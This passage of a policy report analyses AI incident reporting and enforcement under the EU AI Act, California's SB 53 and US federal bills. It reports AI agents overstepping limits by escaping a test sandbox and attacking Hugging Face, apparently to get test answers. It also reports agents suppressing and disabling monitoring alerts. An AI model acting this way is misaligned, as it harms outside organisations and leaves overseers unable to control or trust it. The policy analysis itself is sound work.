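California keeps some control. A developer that chooses the federal standard and then fails to meet it violates SB 53, and the office must withdraw a designation if the federal standard stops being equivalent. If California designated a federal guidance document, which normally binds nobody, following it would become a duty under state law for any developer that opted in. The White House's testing framework does not look like a candidate, since its known terms deal with access to models before release, not with incidents.

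### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of experimental models in an environment that should have kept them off the internet. Agents (programs that carry out tasks with little human direction) running on these models escaped and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. California's attorney general put the number of agents at about 700, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. The agents accessed five customer datasets, but Hugging Face found no effect on other models, datasets or applications that its customers use.

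According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI maintains that it learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face. OpenAI made the incident public on 21 July (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*) and published a longer report on 26 August. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI's announcement.

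How OpenAI found out is a problem for every reporting rule that depends on the developer's awareness. The complaint alleges that for weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had left the test environment. If so, better monitoring would have started the reporting period earlier and might have prevented the attack.

### What the EU could expect

OpenAI had signed the Code, which requires a first report on a cyberattack within five days. OpenAI must have known of its models' involvement by 21 July, when it announced the incident, so its first report was due by 26 July at the latest. The duty to report already applied, although the Commission could not yet fine anyone for a late report.

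It is less certain whether the duty covered this incident. The models were experimental, and the Act excludes some research models. Under the Act, a serious incident must also involve one of the listed harms. Access to five datasets might qualify if it seriously damaged Hugging Face's property, or if the datasets contained Europeans' personal data, because data protection is a fundamental right in the EU. Lawyers disagree about how far the Act applies here. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

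In *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, an article on a training company's website, Hennis (2026) says that OpenAI filed a serious incident report. As the title suggests, a company can file to be safe without accepting that it had to.

Gao reported in August that Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's rapporteurs for the AI Act, had complained that the EU learned of the incident from a company's blog post. Benifei wanted the AI Office to use its powers more actively. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, also criticized the regulators, describing Europe's response as "silence" (quoted in Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

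Benifei's complaint does not prove that OpenAI broke the Code. A signatory has five days to report to the AI Office and need not do so before telling the public, so officials can first learn of an incident from a blog post even when the company meets its deadline. The complaint is stronger as a criticism of the rule. A company that is ready to publish an account of a cyberattack could send it to the regulator an hour earlier, and the Code could require this with almost no added burden.

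Another incident involving OpenAI shows how much reporting depends on the company's own view of what is serious. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported that the company had not formally reported the "RubyGems" incident to the AI Office. A Commission spokesperson confirmed this and said that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI. Euractiv added that the Act is not entirely clear about how severe an incident has to be to require a report.

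OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered documents about their summer incidents, but by October the AI Office had decided that these were insufficient and sent both companies requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report.

### Why California's law did not apply

*California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state concluded the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The first three parts of the definition support that conclusion. There were no reports of deaths or injuries, and nothing suggests damage near $1 billion.

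The part on deception comes closer to covering this incident. OpenAI was testing its models' ability to hack, so the exception for tests designed to provoke deception does not obviously apply. But the agents must also have deceived OpenAI, and getting out of a badly sealed environment is not necessarily deception. Their behaviour must also show a materially increased catastrophic risk. Hundreds of agents attacking an outside company without their developer's knowledge arguably shows such a risk, but the law does not define how large an increase is material.

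A later disclosure fits this part of the definition better. In early October, according to the lawsuit as Boone describes it, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally, rather than testing, had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If the agents used deception to do this, and if their behavior showed a large enough increase in risk, OpenAI had 15 days to tell the Office of Emergency Services. The public cannot check whether it did, because incident reports are exempt from California's public records law.

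State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Pho that the governor should have signed the earlier bill, SB 1047. That bill's wording lends his view some support. It would have required a report within 72 hours if a critical failure of technical controls, or a model acting autonomously in ways no user had requested, demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. New York's legislature used much the same test in the original RAISE Act, before amendments replaced it. Under either text, OpenAI could still have disputed that the risk had increased, but it could not have ruled out a duty to report just because nobody was hurt.

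The current New York and Illinois laws were not in force in July. If regulators there interpret the definition as California does, a similar attack in 2027 would not be reportable in those states either, so the 72-hour limit would not apply.

### The attorney general's investigation

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, did not need an incident report to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He announced a formal investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes the subpoena as covering incidents that resulted from the operations of OpenAI and its models, which is broader than the July attack.

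According to Xinhua's account of the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, though it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. No reporting rule had brought the higher number to light. The other 50 or more incidents may have been minor, since a loss of control could mean that an agent briefly reached a forbidden website or that it broke into a government database. But nobody outside OpenAI can tell how serious they were without the details, which Bonta accuses the company of withholding. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the complaint, which describes OpenAI's reply to the subpoenas as "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted copies of messages.

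Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, alleging that it had misled the public about its safeguards and endangered people by testing dangerous models without proper oversight. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It pointed to the technical report and an independent report it had published, and said that it had notified the affected organisations and was cooperating with Bonta's office. The court has not yet ruled.

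Subpoenas are a slow substitute for incident reports. Bonta's arrived more than two months after OpenAI's announcement, and in November the state was still complaining about missing information. The Code would have required a report of the dates, harm and chain of events within five days, followed by an analysis of the causes.

### Proposals to change the definition

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to widen SB 53. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the company had opposed the law and was the first major laboratory to call for changes to it. OpenAI wants the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents, in which a model's conduct could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. It also wants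 stronger cybersecurity protection throughout a model's development.

This wording would cover the Hugging Face attack, and the word "could" means that developers would have to watch for dangerous conduct before any data is lost. But the proposal would not cover an attack that shut down an outside company's systems without exposing confidential information. It also would not cover an attack on the developer's own systems, although the complaint alleges that OpenAI's agents had gained administrator-level access to some of the company's critical systems. A duty to monitor is also weaker than a duty to report, and California would need both to learn of the next attack from an official report instead of a blog.

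Any change would need a new law, and SB 53's yearly review of definitions does not cover incidents. Singer and colleagues nevertheless say that California must obtain, among other things, better information on serious incidents, and they treat how incident reports are sorted as one of the choices that will shape the system for years.

The best argument for a narrow definition is that someone has to sort the reports. If one company lost control of its agents more than 80 times, a rule that covered every such event at every developer could overwhelm a small state office with trivial reports. California could avoid this by requiring developers to report within days when a model reaches an outside organisation's systems without permission, and to submit a simple list of all other losses of control. Large developers could attach the list to the summaries of internal risk they already send to the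 same office.

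## Enforcement in the European Union

Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand information from providers of general-purpose models, examine their models, order changes or a recall, and impose fines. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the providers' duties did. By early December the Commission had publicly used only the mildest power, requesting information from more than 30 companies, although it was reportedly preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic.

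### Requests for information

Article 91 of the AI Act, as reproduced by Better Regulation, lets the Commission request the documents that Articles 53 and 55 require a provider to draw up, and anything else it needs to judge compliance. The scientific panel can also prompt a request if it needs the information for its work. The AI Office may first hold what the Act calls a "structured dialogue" with the provider. A request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the information required and a deadline, according to the European Commission's *Article 91* page.

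Signatories already give the AI Office much of this material in their frameworks and Model Reports. For a company such as Meta, which did not sign the Code, a request may be the Office's main way to get comparable detail.

### Access to the model

Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate the model itself if the company's documents, which contain only what the company knows and chooses to write down, are not enough to judge compliance. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts and request access to the model through an API (a connection that lets other software use the model) or to its source code.

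*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), a set of procedural rules in force since 10 August, lets Commission officials ask for a model's weights, access to the computers that run it, and the means to inspect and change the model's state while it is running. They can ask for every level of access that the company's own employees have. They can also make the company switch off any logging that would record what they do, so that it can't use the logs to train its next model for their tests.

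The same rules require the Commission to assess an expert's independence by considering any shared ownership, staff or resources, and any contracts the expert has had with AI providers in at least the previous 12 months. A recent contract does not automatically disqualify an expert, which is probably unavoidable in a field where many of the best testers have worked for a developer. The company can object to an expert but must give reasons.

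Before August 2026, the European Commission's access to a model depended on the company that made it. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* describes how OpenAI offered access while Anthropic was under pressure to open its Claude Mythos model to EU institutions. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said at the time that the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos, if needed, once its powers began.

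### Corrective measures and recalls

The European Commission's *Article 93* page lists three kinds of measure. The Commission can tell a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which contain the general duties and the rules on representatives in the EU. It can require safeguards against a systemic risk. It can also restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

The Commission can require safeguards only if its own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. The provision on restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model has no such condition. Read literally, the AI Act would let the Commission take a model off the market without evaluating it, but not order the provider to add a filter. In practice, an evaluation is likely to come first in both cases, because EU law requires measures to be proportionate and a court would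 expect strong evidence for a withdrawal.

A company can avoid an order by offering its own measures to reduce the risk. Suppose the AI Office tested Kestrel, the invented hacking model, and found that its safeguards failed too often. The developer could offer to restrict the hacking functions to vetted security firms and to repeat the office's test after every update. The Commission could make that offer legally binding and close the case. If the developer later opened the functions to everyone, the Commission could reopen the case. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle investigations this way.

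The procedural rules also let the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It can do this if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and an initial look at the evidence suggests a breach. Article 93 doesn't mention interim measures, so a company that lost its European market this way would probably challenge the order in court. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already allows it to restrict a model.

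### Fines

The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the relevant rules of the Act, ignores a request for information or answers it misleadingly, fails to carry out a measure under Article 93, or refuses access to a model. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* gives the same maximum fine for all of these. Christoph gives a lower maximum, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, for refusing information or access, but Article 101 does not contain one.

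The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to providers with turnover above €500 million.

| Worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine | Maximum as a share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| €50 million | €1.5 million | €15 million | 30% |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million | 3% |
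| €2 billion | €60 million | €60 million | 3% |
| €40 billion | €1.2 billion | €1.2 billion | 3% |

The maximum fine is therefore a much larger share of revenue for a small company. The Commission must keep the actual fine proportionate and consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, so a start-up is unlikely to be fined a third of its revenue for submitting documents late.

Turnover is also an imperfect measure for the largest developers. Christoph calculates that Alphabet, Google's parent company, could face a fine of more than €9 billion, because the 3% applies to its whole turnover, including advertising. A company that sells only AI would face a much lower ceiling for the same breach. If a company's turnover doubles every year, 3% of last year's figure is only 1.5% of this year's.

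### The value of a signature

Christoph reports that the Commission promises in its guidelines to place more trust in signatories of the Code, and that other companies can expect more requests for information, and more detailed ones. Article 101, in the version on activeMind.legal's *Article 101* page, also requires the Commission to consider a company's commitments under a code of practice when it sets a fine.

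The article sets no fixed reduction for signatories, and the maximum fine is the same for everyone. A signatory that made an honest mistake while following the Code should have a good argument for a smaller fine. One that ignored its commitments would not, and might even be worse off than a company that never signed, because its signature would help show that it knew what it should have done.

### The company's rights

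Before it fines a company, the Commission has to send its preliminary findings and let the company respond. The company gets at least 21 days and 50 pages, not counting annexes of evidence. Three weeks is short for a dispute about how to test a model, though the company can ask for an extension before the deadline.

After receiving the findings, the company also receives the documents they mention, with other people's business secrets removed. Normally, only outside lawyers and technical experts whose names the Commission has in advance see the full file, and they may not share it with their client. This protects competitors and others who have given the Commission information.

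For other decisions, such as an order to withdraw a model, recital 164 on Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* page refers to the rights in the EU's general law on product checks. That law entitles a company to the reasons for a decision and, unless the matter is urgent, at least ten working days to respond. A company can challenge any of the Commission's decisions at the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

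The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the breach or, if the breach continues, from when it ends. Each step of an investigation, even a request for information, restarts the five years, up to a total of ten. Time spent in court doesn't count toward either limit.

### What the amending regulation changed

The AI Omnibus, formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, did not delay these powers, according to the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor. The amended text on the European Commission's *Article 101* page still has the 3% ceiling.

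| Subject | Effect of the 2026 regulation |
|---|---|
| Duties of general-purpose model providers and the fines for breaking them | No delay |
| Approval of codes of practice | The Commission decides, after an opinion from the AI Board |
| AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model | The AI Office supervises them |
| AI systems built into very large online platforms or search engines | The AI Office supervises them |
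| High-risk systems | Rules postponed to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for systems inside regulated products |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | Extra time until 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Systems that generate sexual images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | New ban from 2 December 2026 |

The third and fourth rows matter most for systemic risk. OpenAI makes both ChatGPT and the models inside it, so one regulator can now trace a risk from the model to the product. But the AI Office has to supervise chatbots as well as models, with the same staff.

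### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers in the EU. Some reports give the date as 29 August, which is when Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, announced the requests on LinkedIn. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, had already quoted a spokesman confirming them on 26 August.

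More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests, but the Commission did not name them. AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that the questions were mostly about safety and copyright. Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their duties under Article 55, according to Mätzler. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* describes questions about how companies protect models against theft, use outside evaluators, respond to the evaluators' advice, and monitor models after release.

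These are sensible subjects for a first round because they concern parts of the Code where a company can look compliant on paper. For example, a company may promise outside testing in its framework, but only the answers show whether anyone acted on the results.

The AI Office's requests were titled "Simple request for information". Under EU competition law, a company can decline to answer a simple request, though any answer it gives must not mislead, and only a formal decision compels a reply. Article 101 of the AI Act makes no such distinction, so a provider that ignored the AI Office's letter because of its title would risk a fine.

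### OpenAI and Anthropic

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic's Claude gained access to three outside organisations. Officials told reporters at the end of the month that both companies had briefed the Commission before going public, according to a news report carried by Euronext. This contradicts MEP Brando Benifei's complaint that the EU learned of the Hugging Face attack from a blog post. The officials added that they might follow up more formally.

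The Commission's tone then hardened. On 11 September Regnier said it was "high time" for the providers to "get their house in order", and pointed out that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that this was the first time the Commission had publicly raised a recall over specific incidents.

By 9 October the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about the attacks, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). They are the only two companies publicly known to have received any. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), citing the news site Rapporteur, reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models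 are becoming harder to monitor. These questions may belong to the October requests or to a later set.

In *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Stanciuc (2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission could open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. So as of 6 December, the Commission had not opened a formal investigation or fined either company.

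The Commission would face two legal problems, the first of which is the exclusion for research. The people who spoke to Bloomberg think the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, but *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that lawyers disputed whether the Act covers such research.

The other difficulty is that the attacks took place before the power to fine took effect on 2 August, and EU law generally forbids retroactive penalties. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could show that a company's risk assessment was still inadequate after that date, or that the company's answers to the requests were misleading. That may be why so many of the questions are about what the companies have changed since.

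### Staff

A Commission official told Soares in July that the AI Office had 145 staff in six teams, with 38 people working on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. Others gave similar figures. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported 36 people in the evaluation unit, and Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a research and advocacy group, said about 35 people worked on enforcement.

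Outside estimates of the staff needed are much higher. According to Christoph, Pour Demain, a policy group that campaigns for stronger enforcement, recommended at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models. The safety and compliance teams together have 72. The Code's chairs wanted 100 in the safety unit alone, more than two and a half times its present size.

The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the AI Office's new enforcement tasks, if the EU's 2027 budget allows. Even if all 38 went to the two teams, the total would be 110. Some of the new staff will presumably have to work on the chatbots and other systems that the AI Office now supervises.

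If 5 to 15 companies have models with systemic risk, as the Code's drafters assumed, the safety team now has between two and a half and eight people for each. That might be enough to read Model Reports closely and investigate one or two companies at a time, but it is not enough to repeat the main tests on every new model, since a company may release several a year. The AI Office can draw on outside help, including the 60-member scientific panel and Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford, its lead scientific adviser on general-purpose models, but these advisers do not replace full-time investigators.

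### A cooperative start

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls the AI Office's technical dialogues with companies a "first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. Mätzler, who dealt with the office on behalf of providers before August, describes its approach then as very cooperative.

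There is a good case for discussing problems with companies before fining them. A conversation between engineers can change how a company tests its next model within weeks, while a contested fine can take years to resolve. The meaning of the Code's central term, "state-of-the-art", is still unsettled, so a company fined early could plausibly claim that nobody had told it what the term required. Early fines may also make companies less open. OpenAI and Anthropic briefed officials before they faced any penalty, and their lawyers might advise against doing so again if the first result were a fine.

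The Commission started slowly under the Digital Services Act too. The rules for very large platforms began to apply in August 2023. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months, and later against TikTok, Meta and others, but it fined nobody in the first year. Christoph argues that the early proceedings still made platforms take the law more seriously.

Critics reply that dialogue leaves the regulator dependent on what companies choose to tell it. The groups Pour Demain, The Future Society and CeSIA wrote an open letter to EU leaders with two MEPs and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. According to Uuk's summary, the signatories want the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, where necessary, removal from the market and fines. They also want the EU to be able to check company declarations, such as those about computing power and test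 results. Touzet told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years".

Some also suspect the Commission of political caution. When the EU announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned of severe consequences. No public evidence shows that this has delayed any AI case, but most of the companies that matter for systemic risk are American, so the threat applies to nearly every large fine the Commission might consider.

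The cooperative side has the better argument on fines so far. Four months is a short time to prove negligence under an untested law. Proceedings in December or January would still fall within Touzet's window and roughly match the pace of the first platform cases.

The critics are more persuasive about evaluations. The Commission can evaluate a model without accusing anyone of wrongdoing, and it must do so before it can order safeguards against a systemic risk. It also had a clear reason to go beyond reviewing documents by October, when it judged those that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered to be insufficient. Asking more questions may produce a fuller account of what went wrong in July, but officials would have to test the companies' current models themselves to find out whether those models would do it again.

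## Enforcement in the United States and the dispute over federal law

California, New York and Illinois rely on lawsuits by their attorneys general to enforce their AI laws, and the penalties are small compared with the revenue of the largest companies. No American regulator can fine an AI developer 3% of its worldwide turnover, as the European Commission can. The state laws may not last, because the White House and members of Congress have been trying to override them since 2025.

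### Who can sue, and for how much

Only California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, which can reach $1 million per violation, depending on severity. A large frontier developer can face a penalty for failing to publish or send a required document, misleading the public about catastrophic risk, failing to report an incident, or not following its own framework. Smaller frontier developers don't face these penalties, even if they break the law by not publishing a transparency report.

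In New York, the new office in the Department of Financial Services collects companies' filings and can write further rules, while the attorney general takes companies to court. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Illinois also assigns enforcement to its attorney general.

Members of the public cannot sue under any of the three laws over a missing framework or a broken safety promise. If an attorney general lacks the staff or the will to act, nobody else can enforce these duties.

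The penalties also depend on how a court counts violations. Suppose Kestrel's developer published its framework 60 days late. SB 53 does not specify whether that is one violation or 60, so the maximum penalty could be $1 million or $60 million. Under the federal bills discussed below, each day would count as a separate violation.

### The same breach in California and Europe

Suppose the developer has $40 billion in yearly revenue and releases Kestrel after the first round of safeguards fails, contrary to its published framework. California could seek $1 million, or about 13 minutes' revenue. A repeat violation in New York could cost about 40 minutes' revenue. If the release also broke the AI Act, the maximum EU fine would be 3% of turnover, or $1.2 billion, which is 1,200 times the California penalty.

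For a company with revenue of €500 million, the EU's maximum is €15 million, still roughly 15 times California's.

Actual fines may be far below these limits, but a company deciding whether to delay a release will compare the possible penalty with the cost of waiting. If another month of work on Kestrel's safeguards would cost the company $100 million in sales, a $1 million penalty gives it little reason to wait.

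### Publicity, contracts and liability

Supporters of disclosure laws can reply that a company that breaches them risks more than the penalty, because bad publicity can drive away customers and investors. But somebody has to discover the breach first, and California requires no audit that would reveal it.

Contracts can put more pressure on developers. A bank that buys access to Kestrel could require the developer to follow the developer's own published framework and to pay for any losses if it does not. Large customers can negotiate such terms, but the terms protect only the customer. They would not cover a hospital that criminals attack with Kestrel, because the hospital has no contract with the developer.

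The hospital could sue for negligence, and its lawyers could use the framework as evidence of what the developer considered careful. Damages can far exceed $1 million. But the hospital would have to prove that the developer's carelessness caused its loss, which is hard when criminals chose the target and might have succeeded with another model.

Older consumer laws probably add the most. California's unfair competition law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, and courts can count many violations in one marketing campaign. In 2022 a state appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh. If a court found that a developer had misled 400,000 Californian subscribers about its safeguards and counted each subscriber as a separate violation, the maximum penalty would be $1 billion, close to the EU fine in the example.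 California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies partly on this law.

SB 53 helps such cases indirectly by requiring companies to publish detailed statements that an attorney general can compare with their conduct. The threat of a suit is still weakest against a company that describes lax practices honestly.

### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices without a new AI law. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an inquiry begun that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the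 agency had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions. A company that advertised Kestrel as safe for hospitals while hiding its failed tests would be an obvious target for enforcement. A practice can be unfair even without a false statement if it causes substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. An attack on an outside company is a harder case because the victim may not have been the developer's customer.

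The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive practice. It seeks an order, which often lasts 20 years, and can then pursue penalties of more than $50,000 for each violation of that order. The order can require outside assessments of the company's practices, so one developer could have duties that federal law does not impose on its competitors.

Consumer law can also apply to voluntary pledges such as the Seoul commitments, because a company that advertises a pledge it does not keep may be deceiving customers. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's advice to companies, warns them to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check that any commitments match what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. The advice is sensible, but companies that follow it may promise less.

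### The failed moratorium and the executive order

The dispute over pre-emption, the displacement of state law by federal law, began before California passed SB 53. In May 2025 the House of Representatives approved a budget bill that would have banned states from enforcing most AI regulations for ten years, without setting any safety duties in their place. Senators tried to keep the ban by tying it to federal broadband money, but on 1 July they voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

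Supporters tried again that autumn with the annual defence bill, but *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* reports that this attempt also failed. John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, called the measure "controversial" and suggested that a compromise might preserve some state powers. The same article describes a $150 million lobbying fight over the issue. One of the main groups defending state laws is Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which receives money from donors concerned about AI safety.

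President Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025. It directed the Department of Justice to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Department of Commerce to identify state laws it considered too burdensome. States with such laws could lose some broadband money. The order also called for a proposal for a federal law.

An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and this one did not stop states from regulating frontier models. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act eight days later, and Illinois followed in July. The order could still make a state hesitate, because defending a law in court costs money even if the state wins. Only Congress could reliably override all three state laws.

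### A three-year freeze

On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, released a draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, which offered federal duties in exchange for pre-emption. The draft copies much of SB 53, including the 10^26 threshold and the safety framework. It would also make large frontier developers hire auditors twice a year, starting within a year of passage.

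These auditors would have a much broader job than those in Illinois, because they would judge whether the company's safeguards were adequate as well as check compliance. The draft's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. Suppose an auditor expected Kestrel to bring $20 billion in benefits a year and estimated a 1% yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss would be $10 billion a year, so Kestrel would pass. If the estimated chance were 3%, the expected loss would be $30 billion a year and Kestrel would fail.

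This gives an auditor a basis for rejecting a weak framework, which no state law does. But the result depends on estimates that nobody can make precisely, and a very profitable model could pass despite a risk most people would reject. The people who would suffer in a disaster might also receive few of the benefits.

CAISI, the federal body that tests models, would license the auditors and could revoke their licences. Licensed auditors would be immune from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by their wilful misconduct. The immunity might attract firms to a risky new profession, but it would also remove one reason for them to be careful.

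Companies could owe up to $1 million per day for each violation. The federal attorney general could sue, and so could state attorneys general who opted in to receive the reports. A pending federal case would bar new state cases over the same violation and suspend existing ones. This would probably allow a weak federal settlement to end a strong state case.

In return, for three years states could not make or enforce any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Laws on the use of AI and general laws, such as those on negligence and unfair competition, would remain in force. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the three states' frontier laws and override a California law on disclosing training data.

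The text is less clear than that about SB 53. It protects state laws on activities "upon or after" deployment, and SB 53's transparency reports are due at deployment. California could therefore argue that it may still require them, even if it could no longer regulate training or internal tests. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concludes only that the clause "could" pre-empt the three state laws.

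The federal duties on frameworks and audits would also expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. Congress could renew the freeze without the duties, leaving developers with neither state nor federal rules. If it renewed neither, the state laws would probably take effect again, since pre-emption blocks a law without repealing it.

Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported opposition to the draft from industry, labour and civil society groups. Brad Carson, ARI's president, told Roll Call that pre-emption would be a "generational mistake" because it would turn today's minimum into a maximum. LawAI, a legal research institute, called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework but opposed passing it as written. It wanted narrower pre-emption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

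### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan spent seven weeks revising the frontier provisions with outside comments, according to Capitol Releases. The result was the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored in July.

It would replace the single revenue test for large developers with a test that also counts spending. A large developer would be one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. This would cover many start-ups that the states' revenue test misses. A very large developer would be one with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending.

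The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) describes the duties at each level. All frontier developers would publish transparency reports and report incidents. Large developers would also publish a framework that met minimum federal requirements and undergo a yearly compliance audit. Very large developers would need a licensed verifier to continuously assess whether their safeguards were adequate. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the rules.

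The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and renewal would require a new finding. The company could demand a quick hearing, where the government would have to justify the order. After that, the company could go to court.

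These safeguards address a problem with the June export control order against Anthropic, which was not based on a public standard. Under the bill, federal officials could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through this procedure. They might still use export controls for other stated reasons.

The penalties are much larger than the states'. Disobeying an emergency order could cost $10 million per violation per day, so one violation lasting 120 days would reach the $1.2 billion EU maximum in the earlier example. Wilful violations would be crimes. For most other breaches, the limit would be $1 million a day, or $365 million for a violation that lasts a year.

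The pre-emption clause is narrower than in June. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, audits or incident reports. The summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of its targets, although the word "new" could suggest that existing laws would survive. Laws protecting children and laws on the use of AI would remain.

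ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticises the pre-emption and points out that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. The revision is weaker on this point than the June draft, which protected employees and contractors from retaliation.

According to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July. LegiScan listed no further action in September. Unless Congress passes the bill before the new members take office in January, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

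### The Senate negotiations

In September, senators were negotiating a different bill. Stan, summarising a Reuters report, says it would impose a duty of care requiring developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. A company could break the law even if it followed its own framework, because the framework itself might be careless. The government could also block the release of certain unsafe models, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court.

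Thune, the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar led the talks. They had not agreed on how much power the government should have or who should run the tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to verify and test models. The bill would override state AI laws, but nobody outside the talks could tell which ones, because the negotiators had published no text by mid-September.

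On 16 September a coalition of campaign groups, including ARI (2026), sent Senate leaders its own minimum demands. The groups want government-written standards, compulsory independent audits, and continued freedom for states to go further. They argue that companies have not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models.

| Proposal | Main duty | Enforcer | Effect on states | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
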